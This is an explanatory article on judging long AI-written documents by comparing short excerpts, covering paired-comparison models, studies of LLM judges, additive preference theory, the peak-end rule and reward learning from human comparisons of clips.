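# Judging long AI outputs by comparing short excerpts

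## The problem and the basic tools

Excerpt comparison is a way to judge long texts written by artificial intelligence (AI) systems without reading them in full. An evaluator shows a judge pairs of short passages, one from each of two texts, asks which passage in each pair is better, and infers from the answers which text is better overall. The method suits documents such as discharge summaries and legal memoranda, where only an expert can judge quality and the expert's time is the main cost.

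A lawyer has half an hour to compare two AI drafts of the same 20-page legal memorandum. If she reads both in full, she has 45 seconds a page, which is skimming. She could instead read ten pairs of half-page passages at three minutes a page, which is closer to how a lawyer reads something she has to rely on. She would then have seen a quarter of the material, and the problem is whether she can learn from ten careful judgments about that quarter what she would have learned from a full reading.

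A *whole output* is the complete text or behaviour being judged. An *excerpt* is a short continuous part of it; researchers who work with video or with an agent's behaviour call this a clip or segment. The *whole-output preference* is the choice a competent judge would make after reading both outputs in full, and the *excerpt verdict* is the choice the evaluator infers from comparisons of their excerpts. The two can differ. For example, a legal draft may win most of the excerpt comparisons even though its main argument rests on an overruled case, cited on a page that nobody sampled.

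### What the verdict is for

How much error an evaluator can tolerate depends on how she will use the verdict. The lawyer is choosing between two documents, so the verdict has to be right about this particular pair, and general figures for a judge's accuracy can mislead her. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 acted as an LLM judge (a large language model that stands in for a human judge) and scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 across the whole set, but at only 0.27 among the answers to a single prompt. Picking the top-scored answer captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over a random pick. Most of the overall agreement arose because some prompts draw poor answers from every system, which doesn't help someone choose between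 two answers to the same prompt.

Excerpt verdicts are more reliable for ranking two systems than for judging a single document. Suppose system A writes the better document on each of 100 tasks, and an excerpt verdict is right 60% of the time, independently from task to task. The majority of the 100 verdicts then favours A with a probability of about 97%. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Professional translators agreed only modestly about individual passages, but the rankings of the translation systems stayed stable under all three annotation methods. The 97% figure depends on the verdicts being independent. If judges lean towards the more fluent writer, that bias recurs across all 100 documents, and taking the majority does not remove it.

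Training a model is the hardest use of excerpt comparisons, because the model learns to produce whatever wins them. The method comes from reinforcement learning, where people compare short clips of an agent's behaviour and a score learned from their answers guides the training. An evaluator training on excerpt verdicts needs evidence that those verdicts still track quality after the model has adapted to them. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model against an LLM judge of native-like writing. Human raters agreed that the model had improved, but LLM evaluators rated the gain 0.6 higher than the humans did.

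### Why judges compare instead of scoring

If the evaluator asks the lawyer to mark each excerpt out of five, the marks will depend on how the lawyer uses the scale, and people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, the expert raters' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of marks each gave at either extreme of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. The correlation between each rater's ranking and the group's consensus ranged from 0.777 to 0.923 when the raters compared pairs, and from 0.714 to 0.870 when they gave marks.

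In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to build a scale from comparisons between pairs. He began from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions will sometimes prefer the first and sometimes the second. Thurstone supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates around a most common value. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more often these fluctuations reverse their order, so the proportion of judgments in favour of one specimen measures its distance from the other. In his simplest version, Case V, every specimen fluctuates equally, and the distance is 1.4142 times the point on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the proportion. A specimen that wins 69% of the time is about 0.70 units ahead, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single specimen's fluctuation.

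The simple version also assumes that seeing one specimen does not change how good the other looks. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe enough for complex material like handwriting, because an unusually fine specimen would probably make the one beside it look only slightly worse. Much of the recent dispute about LLM judges is about whether the assumption is also safe for them.

### The Bradley-Terry model

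The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of Thurstone's model in 1952, and theirs is now the usual choice. It gives each item a hidden quality score and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between the two scores. If draft A has score *a* and draft B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose *a* is 1.2 and *b* is 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.449, and A wins with probability 1/1.449, or 69%. The evaluator usually works the other way round, from wins to scores, by taking the natural logarithm of the odds:

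a − b = ln( p / (1 − p) )

If judges prefer A in 69 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 69/31, or about 2.23, and the natural logarithm of the odds gives the score difference of 0.8. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

In his later survey, *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley recommends comparison when no natural measuring scale exists and reports that his model and Thurstone's give very similar results in practice. The Bradley–Terry model has many other justifications. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) adds a proof that, under plausible constraints, it is the simplest model available by an explicit measure of simplicity.

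With more than two items, the evaluator finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. One of Bradley's examples is a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons. Nobody compared the third variant with the fourth, but judges compared both with the first and second, and the fitted scores imply that the third would beat the fourth about 62% of the time. This prediction assumes that a single number per item is enough. Bradley gives a test of that assumption, and the taste data pass it. He writes that when the model fails, one item often has a characteristic that the others lack, and judges react to that characteristic whenever the item appears. Judges might well react this way to a memorandum with one glaring error.

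His other example shows how pooling judges' choices can mislead. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The first judge chose the diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The judges wanted different things from pork, but adding their choices together gives 8, 12 and 10, which makes the diets look about equally good. Two lawyers, one who prizes caution and one who prizes a clear answer, could cancel each other out in the same way.

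### What the evidence says about comparing

The case for comparing rather than scoring is fairly good for human judges, with limits. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to compare pairs. They converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors, or disagreements for the two tasks with no right answer.

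| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Originality, clarity and relevance of taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparison also won in the other three tasks. But the margin is small for the two tasks in the table that involve judging text, and comparison presumably saves time partly because judges give one answer per pair instead of two. A comparison also provides only one bit of information, less than a number does. Shah and colleagues show that estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as judgments accumulate, so comparison is more accurate only where its noise per judgment is low enough. They advise measuring the noise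 of both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing.

Experts gain less from comparison than the crowd did when judging circles and cities. When the translators recruited by Song and colleagues marked errors in one translation at a time, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. Marking errors in two translations side by side raised it to 0.25 and 0.36. Simply picking the better translation gave 0.24 for both language pairs, hardly an improvement, but at about two thirds of the cost. In the side-by-side settings, agreement was highest on the shortest passages. This is mildly encouraging for using excerpts, although judges can agree about a passage and still be wrong about the document it came from.

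None of this solves the problem of length. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a small study with eight participants, found that comparisons produced higher agreement but no significant time saving, since a judge has to read two captions for every answer. The attorneys in *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared whole legal documents, so they also had two texts to read for each answer, and those texts were much longer. Comparison makes judgments more consistent, but any reduction in reading has to come from using excerpts.

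Evidence on whether LLM judges do better when shown two texts together is mixed. The strongest recent result in favour comes from the MENLO dataset, which holds 6,423 pairs of responses in 47 language varieties. Whitehouse and colleagues showed eight language models either one response to a prompt or both, and asked them to grade each response from 1 to 5. They inferred which response a model preferred from its grades instead of asking directly. Seeing both responses raised the models' accuracy at predicting the human preference (win, loss or tie) by roughly 10 to 18 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, it rose from 41.7% to 59.2%. Showing a model three graded examples instead helped much less. The second response therefore seems to work as an anchor, even when the judge is asked only for grades. However, the human annotators had also graded the two responses side by side, which may favour a judge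 working under the same conditions. The responses were also short, averaging about a page.

The standard objection to comparison comes from *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), which tested LLM judges on two sets of answer pairs. On ordinary pairs, comparison was more accurate than scoring, by 69.4% to 52.3% for GPT-4o. On adversarial pairs, where one answer looks polished but fails to follow the instruction, scoring was more accurate, by 78.1% to 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and 52.4% to 36.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 87.8% to 85.9% for GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that in 64 of them the judge had correctly described the flaw in the answer it then chose. Their remedy is to have the judge write about each answer separately before comparing them. This brought GPT-4o mini back to 78.1% on the adversarial pairs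 but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary ones by about three points.

Later work gives less reason to expect that better models will avoid this problem, as the shrinking gap had suggested they might. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took the answer that a judge had rejected, rewrote it to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and asked again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and 9% when it scored them separately. Of the four models tested, the two large ones did no better overall than the two small ones. Scoring has its own biases, though. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that LLM judges working from a rubric are influenced by the order of the possible scores and the criteria.

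Judges tie far more often when they score answers separately than when they compare them directly, which makes them harder to distract but less useful to someone who has to choose. Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers designed to be equal in quality. Scoring judges correctly gave identical scores to 85–93% of the pairs, while comparing judges declared a tie in only 2–7%. Landesberg tested 7,000 pairs that mostly did differ in quality. GPT-5's scores tied on 59.8% of them, against 3.9% under direct comparison, and comparison raised the share of the possible gain that its choices captured from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some of the pairs were very easy, which inflates both figures. But where the scores tied and the reference labels did not, comparison was right in 78.5% of the cases where it picked an answer.

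If the aim is to rank many items, scores may work as well as comparisons. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini judge 232 conference submissions from their abstracts. Direct scores correlated with the human reviewers' scores at 0.422, and Elo ratings, which apply the Bradley-Terry formula one comparison at a time, at 0.410. Direct scoring had initially looked much worse because it placed almost every paper above the acceptance threshold. On a larger set of 11,513 submissions, Huang and Zhou moved the threshold to match the true rejection rate, and direct scoring then did better than Elo with about a quarter of the model calls. The lawyer with two drafts has no threshold to set, so this result is only weak evidence against using comparison in her case.

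It seems reasonable, then, to compare excerpts, and to be more careful when the judge is a language model. Two AI drafts are usually both fluent, which favours comparison, but polished prose can also contain a plausible mistake, as it does in the adversarial pairs. Having the judge write about each excerpt before choosing is an easy precaution. Another is to repeat the comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put the same closely matched pairs to two small OpenAI models 50 times each, in shuffled order, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority.

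### The steps in order

An evaluator who wants to judge long outputs by their excerpts has five things to do:

1. Decide whether, for this kind of document, the quality of the parts settles the quality of the whole. If it does not, no amount of sampling will help.
2. Cut the two outputs into excerpts, pair excerpts that do the same job, and decide how much of the surrounding text the judge sees.
3. Choose how many pairs to show, and which ones, within the time the judge has.
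4. Combine the answers into an excerpt verdict and say how uncertain it is.
5. Have judges read some of the outputs in full, and count how often the excerpt verdict matches their whole-output preference.

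## When the quality of the parts determines the quality of the whole

The lawyer may judge all ten pairs of passages correctly and still choose the worse memorandum. What is true of the passages carries over to the document only under certain conditions, and ordinary documents can break every one of them. There are five:

1. *The value of one part does not depend on the others.* In one section of a memorandum, the client's deadline for suing is in March. In another, the recommended plan is to sue in June. Each section reads well by itself, and together they are useless.
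2. *All the parts share a common scale.* Draft A of a discharge summary has the clearer social history, and draft B has the clearer medication list. One win each is a tie only if the two sections matter equally, and to the patient's family doctor they don't.
3. *The excerpts represent the whole.* A memorandum has fifteen pages of background and five of analysis. Passages drawn at random come mostly from the background, which is three quarters of the text but a small part of what the client is paying for.
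4. *Nothing important lies outside every excerpt.* A discharge summary omits a blood test whose result was still pending when the patient went home. Every passage in it is accurate, and no passage shows the gap.
5. *No single part can sink the whole.* A discharge summary lists methotrexate as a daily dose instead of a weekly one. That mistake can kill the patient, and nine excellent sections do not make up for it, though a sample of excerpts could easily miss the line.

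An evaluator can partly address the common scale and the choice of excerpts by weighting the sections and sampling them sensibly. She has less control over whether sections interact, whether something is missing and whether one mistake is fatal, because these depend on the documents and on what people use them for.

### Independence and additive quality

Quality is *additive* when the quality of the whole equals a weighted sum of the qualities of its parts. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved the additive representation theorem, the main result on when a person's preferences have this form. W. M. Gorman made the theorem's central condition much easier to check in 1968, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa brought the theory to decision analysts in their 1976 textbook on decisions with multiple objectives.

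The central condition is *mutual preferential independence*. A judge can rank different versions of a group of sections in a memorandum, such as the facts and the argument, by which gives the better memorandum when the other sections are held fixed. If her ranking stays the same whatever the other sections contain, the group is preferentially independent of them. The sections are mutually preferentially independent if this is true of every group.

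In symbols, let *a* and *b* be two versions of the group, let *c* and *d* be two versions of everything else, and read ≽ as "is at least as good as". The group is preferentially independent of the rest if, for all *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*,

(a, c) ≽ (b, c) implies (a, d) ≽ (b, d)

If every group passes, and some background assumptions hold, then each part *i* has a value function vᵢ such that, for any two documents x and y with *n* parts,

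x ≽ y exactly when v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ)

Writing each value as an importance weight times a quality, wᵢqᵢ, turns this into the weighted sum.

The background assumptions are fairly demanding. The judge must be able to rank any two documents, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C. The quality of each part must vary smoothly, and a small enough change to a part must never reverse a clear preference. It must be possible to combine any version of one part with any version of the others. At least three parts must matter, because with only two the proof needs a further condition on how the judge trades one off against the other. Real texts meet these assumptions only approximately, but the independence condition is the most likely to fail badly.

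It is tempting to think that parts are independent as long as improving any one of them always improves the whole. That is not enough. Suppose a memorandum has a summary of the facts, an argument and a set of authorities, and its quality is

summary + (argument × authorities)

because a good argument is worth more when good cases support it. With positive scores, a better version of any section always raises the total. Draft A scores 3 for its summary and 1 for its argument, draft B scores 1 and 2, and both cite the same authorities. If those authorities are weak and score 1, A wins by 4 to 3. If they are strong and score 3, B wins by 7 to 6. Which draft is better therefore depends on a section where the two are identical. Comparing excerpts would never reveal this, since the two sets of authorities tie in both cases.

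A memorandum with ten parts has 1,022 groups of parts, leaving out the empty group and the whole document, which is too many to check. Gorman showed that, as long as every part matters, it is enough to check the nine overlapping pairs (parts 1 and 2, parts 2 and 3, and so on). An evaluator could run one of these checks by splicing documents. She would ask a lawyer to choose between two versions of the facts and argument, first with weak authorities in both and then with strong ones, and see whether the choice reverses. Even as a thought experiment, this quickly finds the sections that interact.

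The theorem does not show that the parts of any real document are independent. Its values also come from choices between whole documents, and a judge who sees only a passage may choose on other grounds, such as fluency. The theorem guarantees that a common scale exists but does not provide one. Knowing which of two excerpts is better does not reveal how much a better medication list is worth compared with a better social history.

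If draft A has the better version of every part, the evaluator can conclude that A is better overall with much less theory. The only assumption needed is that improving any one part always improves the whole, as in the memorandum with the multiplied scores. Replacing B's parts with A's one at a time would then improve the draft at each step until it became A, so A is better whatever the weights. But ten pairs of excerpts that cover a quarter of a memorandum cannot show that one draft is better in every part, and when two drafts are close in quality, each will usually win some of the comparisons.

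Critical errors fit the theory in some cases but not in others. Independence fails if a wrong methotrexate dose makes a discharge summary so dangerous that the doctor no longer cares how good the follow-up plan is. If she always puts safety first and uses the other sections only to break ties, independence holds but smoothness fails, and no set of finite weights reproduces her ranking. If the error only lowers the total by a large amount, say 50 points, the sum still works, but counting wins treats the 50-point loss like any other loss.

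### Seven small wins and three large losses

Counting wins can mislead even when neither draft has a fatal flaw. Suppose ten pairs of excerpts cover everything in two drafts, all excerpts are scored on the same scale, and a draft's quality is the sum of its excerpts' scores. Draft A is better by 1 point in each of seven pairs, and draft B is better by 3 points in each of the other three. A wins 70% of the comparisons, but its leads add up to 7 points and B's add up to 9, so B is the better draft.

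The judge in this example makes no mistakes, and nothing is missing from the sample, so more judges or more excerpts would not help. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the overall share of wins would not help either, because it turns 70% into a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of the worse draft.

This pattern is probably common with AI drafts. One draft may be slightly smoother almost everywhere, while the other correctly states three points of law that the first gets wrong. Sections that differ in importance have the same effect as leads that differ in size. If every lead is 1 point but B's three wins come in sections that count three times as much, the total is again 9 to 7 in B's favor.

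Judges' mistakes can make the count less misleading. Suppose each judgment follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the points as score differences. A then wins a pair where it leads by 1 point 73% of the time, and a pair where it trails by 3 points 5% of the time. Its expected total drops from 7 wins to about 5.3. If the differences are harder to see, so that each point counts half as much in the formula, the two chances become 62% and 18%, and A expects 4.9 wins, which puts B narrowly ahead, as it should be.

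When two excerpts are hard to tell apart, the chance of winning rises roughly in proportion to the difference between them, so counting wins works like adding up the differences. When the differences are obvious, the better excerpt wins nearly every time whether its lead is moderate or large, so the count no longer reflects the size of the lead. An evaluator should therefore trust a count of wins least when her judges find the choices easy. Asking them how much better the winning excerpt is can recover some of the lost information.

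### Whether people add up the parts

All of this assumes that a reader of the whole document adds up its parts, but people don't seem to do that when they look back on an experience. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water (14 °C) for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters warmed the water by about a degree. Most of the students found the extra 30 seconds less painful but still unpleasant. The order of the trials varied among students.

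The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. The choice depended on the better ending. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. On average, the students correctly judged the long trial to be longer. After comparing the two durations, one of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." In a replication without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

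Kahneman and colleagues explain the result by what became known as the *peak-end rule*. People judge an episode mainly by its most intense moment and its last moment, and they largely ignore how long it lasted. In an earlier experiment they describe, participants saw discomfort ratings that someone else had supposedly given every five minutes. Participants judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8. The extra five minutes raise the total from 15 to 19 but lower the average of the worst and last ratings from 8 to 6.

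Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found the same pattern in hospital patients undergoing colonoscopies. Patients reported their discomfort every minute and later judged the whole procedure. Kahneman and colleagues report that the procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, and that duration had no significant effect on the later judgments. Discomfort at the worst and final moments predicted those judgments well.

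*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) then tested, in a randomised trial of 682 patients, whether a better ending changes the memory. For half of them, the doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Pain in the final minutes averaged 1.7 out of 10 in this group and 2.5 in the other. Patients who had the longer ending remembered less total discomfort, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9 in the other group. The effect was small, about a fifth of the standard deviation between patients.

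The evidence that people don't add up the moments of an experience is stronger than the evidence that they judge it only by its peak and end. In the colonoscopy trial, remembered discomfort correlated most strongly with the average pain during the procedure (0.56), followed by the peak (0.44), the final minutes (0.33) and the duration (0.10). *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and later evaluations. The average predicted evaluations about as well, and duration had essentially no effect.

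The rule also seems to be weaker for experiences that aren't painful or dramatic. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026) describes a study of ordinary days in three national samples, in which the time-weighted average of people's feelings best predicted how they rated the day. They largely ignored how it ended. *Mental effort and discomfort* covers a situation closer to reading, in which people did a demanding mental task. The average, the peak and the end each helped to predict how much effort and discomfort they remembered, but the total did not.

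If judges of documents behave in the same way, comparing excerpts will reflect some parts of their judgment better than others. A representative sample of excerpts can estimate an average. An average differs from a sum when the two documents have different lengths, which matters when the evaluator combines the answers. A random sample will often miss the worst passage and the last one, so an evaluator who thinks these carry extra weight would have to include the ending on purpose and search for the worst passage.

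It isn't clear that the rule carries over. The people in these studies were recalling how something felt. A lawyer comparing two memoranda can reread them, and she is judging how useful they are, not how pleasant they were to read. But she can't hold 20 pages in mind at once, so her overall view rests partly on memory, and the worst mistake and the closing recommendations are likely to stand out.

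If lawyers do weigh the worst passage heavily, they may be right to. Rejecting a memorandum for one terrible page may be good judgment, since the client could rely on that page, whereas choosing 30 more seconds of pain is a mistake by the chooser's own standards, as Kahneman and colleagues argue. Extra weight on the ending is harder to defend, unless the ending holds the advice. If a polished conclusion sways a lawyer who reads both drafts in full, and the excerpt comparison favors the other draft, the excerpt comparison may be the better guide to quality. An evaluator who treats full readings as the standard should at least ask judges for their reasons.

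### Local, global and mixed qualities

Whether the five conditions hold depends on which qualities the judge cares about. She can assess a *local* quality, such as grammar, from the passage itself. A *global* quality, such as completeness, belongs to the whole document, and a *mixed* quality is partly local and partly global. If experts mostly chose documents for their local qualities, excerpts would be a good substitute for the whole.

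The best evidence on why experts prefer one answer over another comes from *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, by Xu, Song and colleagues (2023). They hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare pairs of answers to questions from online forums. Some answers came from people and some from GPT-3, an early large language model. The experts made 260 judgments about 140 pairs, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, and explained each choice in a paragraph.

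Xu and colleagues then took 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 by crowd workers from an earlier project. They recorded which of nine qualities each explanation mentioned and which had decided the choice. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' explanations and 20 of the crowd workers'. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowd workers'. Ease of understanding decided more choices than any other quality in both groups. Crowd workers were more likely than experts to base their choice on conciseness and specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject. The two groups had judged different questions, which may explain some of the contrast.

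Two of the experts' explanations show the difference between local and global qualities. One expert marked down an answer about blood clots for claiming that blood thinners break up clots, which they do not. Another expert could have caught that error by reading only the sentence that contained it. In a comparison of two answers about baldness, the expert preferred the one that gave both hormonal and environmental causes to the one that gave a single theory, but added that both answers left out genetics, the main cause. Someone reading only an excerpt could not have known that the rest of the answer left it out too.

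In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled a much larger dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between pairs of long answers. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, they used software and language models to score every answer on nine qualities, then fitted a statistical model that predicts the preferred answer from the differences in those scores. The model gives each quality a weight, and a larger positive weight means that a one-point advantage in that quality raises the predicted chance of winning more. The table lists these weights and labels each quality as local, mixed or global. The labels are a matter of judgment and do not come from either study.

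| Quality | Kind | What an excerpt shows | Weight found by Jahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Local | Nearly everything | −0.04 |
| Fluency | Local | Nearly everything | 0.09 |
| Specificity | Local | Whether the claims are precise | 0.04 |
| Accuracy of a statement | Local | Whether it is true, if the judge knows the subject or has the sources | 0.05 |
| Ease of understanding | Mixed | Clear sentences, but not whether the argument is easy to follow throughout | Not scored |
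| Conciseness | Mixed | Wordy sentences, but not repetition between sections | 0.17 |
| Relevance | Mixed | Whether the passage bears on the question, if the judge can see the question | −0.31 |
| Use of examples | Mixed | Whether an example is apt, but not whether another section has a better one | 0.12 |
| Coherence and structure | Global | Only the order of ideas inside the passage | 0.59 |
| Completeness | Global | Almost nothing | 0.41 |
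| Consistency | Global | Only contradictions inside the passage | Not scored |

The two largest positive weights in this model belong to global qualities, and local qualities hardly matter, which looks bad for judging by excerpts. But the weights call for caution because about 70% of the sampled preferences come from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the dataset counts a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher score. Forum voters often can't tell whether an answer is correct, so the tiny weight on accuracy is weak evidence of how a doctor or a lawyer would judge. Xu and colleagues' experts, by contrast, mentioned accuracy more than anything else.

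The scores are also rough. A language model rated coherence, for instance, and may have given higher scores to answers that were just better overall. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance got a negative weight because long-winded answers scored high on relevance and still lost, so the weight presumably doesn't mean that people dislike relevant answers. Relevance, coherence and completeness also probably tend to rise together, which makes their separate weights hard to interpret. The model based on the nine scores picked the preferred answer 68% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o at 69%, so much of what determined people's choices is either missing from the scores or noise.

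A judge who sees equal-sized excerpts cannot take the length of the full answers into account, though length can help predict which answer experts prefer. When Xu and colleagues tested automatic ways of predicting their experts' choices, picking the longer answer was right 68% of the time. The best trained model was right 69% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other about 80% of the time. The experts may have preferred longer answers because they were more complete, or because they looked more thorough.

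The answers in that study averaged only about 100 words, so a half-page excerpt would have contained most of them whole. Completeness, consistency and structure are probably harder to get right over 20 pages, and contradictions are harder to find. A larger share of choices may therefore depend on these qualities when the documents are long, which is when excerpts would save the most time. But a long document also contains many more individual statements that could be false, and a careful expert can catch those in an excerpt.

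Experts also weigh the qualities differently. Chance-corrected agreement among Xu and colleagues' experts ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, and their explanations suggest that they often saw the same strengths and weaknesses but cared about different ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score for an answer is not meaningful, and that evaluators should judge qualities such as accuracy and completeness separately. The lawyer must still choose one memorandum to send to her client, but she can decide beforehand how much each quality matters to this client, and use excerpts only to judge the qualities they can show. For completeness, a checklist is likely to work better. Someone can check in seconds whether a discharge summary mentions a pending blood test, without comparing any prose.

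## Learning a score for the whole from comparisons of clips

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries out actions and learns to choose the ones that bring the most reward. The reward for a whole run is defined as the sum of the rewards for its steps, which made reinforcement learning a good place to start judging behaviour by its parts. It is doubtful that the quality of a memorandum adds up in this way.

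Normally a programmer writes the reward function, the formula that gives each step its reward. For many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues instead learned the reward function from people's choices between short video clips. A judge only has to recognise good behaviour, which is often easier than demonstrating it.

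### From choices to scores

The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts, a program picks pairs of clips from its behaviour and sends them to a judge, and a neural network called the *reward predictor* learns from the judge's answers to score every step. The agent trains to maximise its total score, which produces new behaviour and new clips.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The judge can choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie, or say she can't tell. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards the pairs she can't judge.

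The reward predictor adds up its step scores within each clip and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between the two totals into a probability that the judge will prefer clip 1. For example, if the three steps of clip 1 score 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the three steps of clip 2 score 0.4 each, the totals are 2.0 and 1.2, and the probability is 69%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' actual answers as probable as possible. It does so by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single choice is

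loss = −ln(the probability that the predictor gave to the judge's choice)

If the judge picks clip 1, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If she picks clip 2, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training then lowers the scores of steps like those in clip 1 and raises the scores of steps like those in clip 2. One answer from the judge doesn't show which step made the difference, but over hundreds of answers the same kinds of step appear in many different clips, so training can estimate a separate score for each kind.

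Taken literally, the formula makes a mistake on a very unequal pair almost impossible. If the totals differ by 10 and the judge presses the wrong key, the loss is about 10, and that one slip can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time:

P(judge picks clip 1) = 0.9 × P(clip 1 beats clip 2) + 0.05

No choice then has a probability below 5%, and no single answer can cost more than about 3.

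### Choosing pairs on which predictors disagree

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward predictors, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their scores. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge next. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each predictor to estimate the chance that the judge would prefer clip 1, and kept the pairs where the estimates varied most. If the estimates are 10%, 50% and 90%, the judge's answer will be strong evidence against at least one predictor. Three estimates of 50% may mean that the clips are close, but the program would pass over that pair because the predictors agree.

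The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Christiano and colleagues found that it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation, and would ideally have chosen pairs by how useful the answer was likely to be.

Nine years later, disagreement is still the most common way to choose pairs by uncertainty, according to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026). The main alternative is information gain, which estimates how much an answer would narrow down the possible reward functions. It works well for simple reward functions but is hard to compute for large neural networks.

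For language models, it isn't clear that choosing pairs cleverly helps much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a method based partly on uncertainty against random choice, with the same number of comparisons for each, and found random choice hard to beat. One possible reason is that a modern model already produces good candidates to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) instead looks for pairs of answers that probably differ a lot in quality, on the hypothesis that the size of the difference matters more for training than how good either answer is.

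When an evaluator compares two memoranda on the passages where predictors disagree, the share of passages that a draft wins is weak evidence of its overall quality, because those passages are not a representative sample. This is less of a problem for a reward predictor, which learns a score for each kind of step instead of counting wins.

### What the clips taught the agents

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure success. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match ordinary training on the true rewards. Judges took 3 to 5 seconds per answer, so 700 answers took an hour at most. The judges evaluated less than 1% of what the agent did.

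The method also worked where no reward function existed. The researchers themselves compared clips 900 times in under an hour, and from those answers a simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time.

Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human answers for each game, were more mixed. Christiano and colleagues also ran the method with the human judge replaced by a program that always picked the clip with more true reward. With 3,300 of the program's answers, the agent matched or came close to ordinary training on Pong and BeamRider. On Breakout and Space Invaders, it improved a great deal but did not reach the level of ordinary training. Human answers usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

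In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human judgments did better than agents trained on the true rewards. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. Human judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid changing the colour of its blocks, the agent never got past the first level when it learned from human answers. With enough of the program's answers, it eventually did about as well as an agent trained the ordinary way. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. If so, the scores failed because people couldn't see from a clip what mattered. The same could happen with a paragraph from the middle of a legal argument.

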